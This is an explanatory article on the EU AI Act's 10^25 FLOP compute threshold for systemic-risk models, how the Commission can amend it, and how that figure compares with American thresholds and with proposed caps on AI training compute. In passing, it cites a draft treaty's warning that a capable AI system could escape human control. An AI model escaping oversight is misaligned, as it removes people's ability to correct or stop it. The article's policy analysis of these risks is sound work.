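Under Article 51(3), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks and indicators.

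The compromise text of 6 December 2023 had said only that the Commission "is empowered to" adopt such acts, which would have left the decision entirely to the Commission. The word "shall" in the Act creates a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when that duty arises, and the Act sets no deadline.

The procedure in Article 97 has five steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts appointed by each member state. Under its general rules for such measures, it normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
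2. The Commission adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. An objection from either blocks the act. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend the text.
5. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

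Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power to change the threshold. Otherwise, the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them opposes the renewal.

These rules make the threshold much easier to change than the rest of the Act, because neither Parliament nor the Council has to vote in favour. The process is still slow for a threshold that experts want to review every six months, since scrutiny alone can take that long. A threshold defined relative to the largest known training run would need fewer amendments, but it is unclear from Article 51(3) whether the Commission could replace a fixed number with a formula.

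The Commission's power covers amending the thresholds and adding benchmarks, but does not expressly include abolishing the compute presumption. The Commission could partly address Hooker's objection by adding tests of ability, but removing compute from the law would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

A government could ask the EU courts to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for adopting delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. A similar case about the threshold would be harder to win because Article 51(3) sets no deadline.

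### The review since 2025

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Both were among the governments that had opposed binding rules in 2023. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification, although the Act already allows providers to contest it. The Commission intended to brief member states in September 2025 on its plans for an update. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and the 2026 amendments from that effort did not change the threshold.

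In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for measures implementing the Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the list included a review of the compute threshold, ranked below procedural rules for enforcement. Citing the same document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the criteria for designating models with systemic risk were among the items the Commission had moved down. It was unclear whether the Commission was ruling out work on those items in 2026.

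This order of priorities conflicts with the case for raising the threshold. With a higher threshold, more capable models would be covered only if the Commission designated them, and it had postponed work on the criteria for doing so. The Commission can already apply the criteria in Annex XIII, but they do not specify how to weigh a benchmark score against, for example, the number of users.

A review does not commit the Commission to a change. Two months after the list, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. As of early December 2026, there is no known proposed or adopted delegated act that would change the threshold. One adopted that month would normally not take effect before March 2027.

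## How the figure is used in debates about capping AI training

The AI Act sets no limit on training compute, but some researchers and campaigners want governments to prohibit training runs above a fixed amount. The caps they propose range from a tenth of the EU's figure to a hundred times it. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a cap equal to the EU's figure, 10^25 FLOP.

### Why a good trigger can be a bad cap

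*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that training compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a model's risk is acceptable, and should serve only as an initial filter. The paper distinguishes compute thresholds from risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and at what probability. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold names an ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards.

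A cap uses training compute to decide whether a model may be built, a decision that Koessler and colleagues would not base on compute. This makes mistakes more serious. Under the EU's presumption, a harmless model above the threshold undergoes some unnecessary testing, whereas a cap would prohibit anyone from building it. The EU can also designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, but a cap has no equivalent unless its drafters add one.

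Supporters of caps answer that they have no better measure. A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025 describes limits on what models can do as preferable, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty warns that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control, so testing it after training might be too late. This is a reasonable argument for using compute, but it does not support any particular number.

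The EU may need to raise its threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, whereas a cap on training compute meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

### The American thresholds

The American thresholds also trigger obligations, but at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order were to apply at that level until the Secretary of Commerce defined more detailed criteria. No known model had crossed it by the end of 2024, when about 20 appeared to be above the EU's threshold (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

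California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold, but its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

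### Caps below the EU threshold

Andrea Miotti, who now leads the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). States would also regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU figure. The draft justifies using compute as a proxy for capability but does not explain the choice of 10^24. Miotti published it in November 2023, weeks before EU negotiators settled on 10^25, so the cap cannot have been based on the EU's final number.

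The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the same cap and much more detail. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would both have to approve each monitored run in writing.

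They propose such a low cap mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. They expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current algorithms, and they want a buffer in case algorithms improve. The cap is slightly below the compute used for some models near the 2025 frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for a limit below what states already have.

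The numbers also depend on what inspectors could enforce. Anyone could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with unmonitored hardware would be possible but impractical.

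The agreement does not derive its cap from the EU's threshold, and nothing in it suggests that the EU figure influenced the cap. It mentions the AI Act for its protection of whistleblowers, and it lists the Joint Research Centre study among works on whether compute thresholds are appropriate at all.

### Caps at or above the EU threshold

PauseAI's published proposal would allow companies to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they can guarantee safety. It puts a model in that class if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, if it has more than a trillion parameters, or if its developer expects it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The comparison with GPT-4 is enough to explain the 10^25 figure. EU negotiators probably had the same model in mind, so the match with the AI Act's threshold is weak evidence that either group copied the other.

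Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap a hundred times higher than the Act's threshold in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second once trained. Aguirre chose a total larger than any existing model had used, and accepts that another number might be better. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that only a quite low cap would be likely to prevent less extreme but still dangerous systems, and would deal with those mainly through legal liability and licensing.

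Aguirre's plan would require developers to report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre criticises the AI Act for weak enforcement against American companies and for failing to prohibit superintelligence, but does not connect this reporting threshold with the Act's. The essay's appendixes instead describe the revoked US order as a slightly weaker version of the same requirement.

Aguirre's count is also broader than the Commission's, because it includes the compute used to train a distilled model's parent. A distilled model could be above 10^25 FLOP by Aguirre's count and below it by the Commission's.

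ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre endorses the plan but describes it as more centralised, because it would route all frontier development through a single international body, and expects it to need even more political will. In a separate policy brief, ControlAI calls for national regulators that would license frontier developers and enforce safety standards above certain levels of compute and general ability. Compute would act as a trigger there, much as it does in the EU.

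### How a fixed cap weakens

If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls by a factor of *g*^*t* over *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a rate of three, which gives 3^3.5, or about 47, over three and a half years. A developer could then use roughly 2×10^23 FLOP to reach the ability that took 10^25 at the start, and a run at a cap of 10^25 would match a run of about 4.7×10^26 FLOP using the old methods.

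The rate is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Aguirre cites a slightly slower rate for image recognition. The differences compound:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over 3.5 years | Compute then needed to match 10^25 FLOP at the start |
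|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 8-fold | 1.3×10^24 |
| 2.5-fold (image recognition) | 25-fold | 4×10^23 |
| 3-fold | 47-fold | 2×10^23 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | about 340-fold | 3×10^22 |

Even the slowest rate would use up most of a tenfold safety margin in that time. But the estimates for language models are based on how well a model predicts text, so they may not apply to a specific dangerous skill. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

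Miotti, Aguirre, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI all provide for lowering their caps, but the caps would get harder to enforce as they fell. If the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP fell 47-fold, it would be about 2×10^22 FLOP, which the 16 unmonitored chips could reach in just over two weeks. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They admit that such a ban is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

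A cap on training compute can also fail even if training methods don't improve, because developers can use more compute for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute when a model answers can replace about 99% of its training compute. On that estimate, a model trained at a cap of 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27, though it would need much more compute per answer. A ban on training runs alone doesn't address this, but Aguirre's limit on running speed partly does.

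### Models already above the line

The effect of a cap at 10^25 FLOP on the dozens of models already above that level would depend on what the cap prohibits. Miotti's treaty would ban developing, possessing or using systems above its limit. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, companies would have to withdraw GPT-4 and most of the leading models released since. Governments could enforce this against a company that runs a model on its own servers, but they could not recover every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

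Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. They count between 50 and 100 models above their own cap as of mid-2025. To stop developers from improving these instead, they would limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new ones. By Erben and colleagues' figures, the post-training of DeepSeek's R1 used about eight times that much compute.

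A cap at 10^25 FLOP that spared existing models would need a rule for counting further training of those models. If the rule counted compute cumulatively, as the AI Act does, any further training of a model already above the line would be illegal, including training to make it safer. If it counted only new runs, developers could keep adding to old models through a series of runs that each stayed under the cap. Either way, companies that already had larger models would keep an advantage over newcomers, who could not legally train one of the same size. Better algorithms would gradually reduce that advantage, but they would also weaken the cap.

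Aguirre's cap avoids most of these problems because it exceeded the training compute of every existing model when he proposed it. However, it may restrict very little. According to Anthropic, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a tenth of the compute that Aguirre would permit, although he counts compute more broadly, which could give higher totals.

### Limits based on perplexity

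In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He meant that they should take enough time to make the models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Amodei did not mention Europe, although much of what he described was already law there for models with systemic risk.

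OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Each limit would therefore be a cap until the company met the condition for passing it. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

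**perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)**

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

A limit on perplexity would not weaken as algorithms improve, as a compute cap does, because a developer with better algorithms would still reach it, only with less compute. However, a developer can only forecast perplexity before training, unlike compute, and the result depends on the text used for the test.

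Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Training compute includes the operations spent on reinforcement learning, so a compute cap would be harder to get around in this way.
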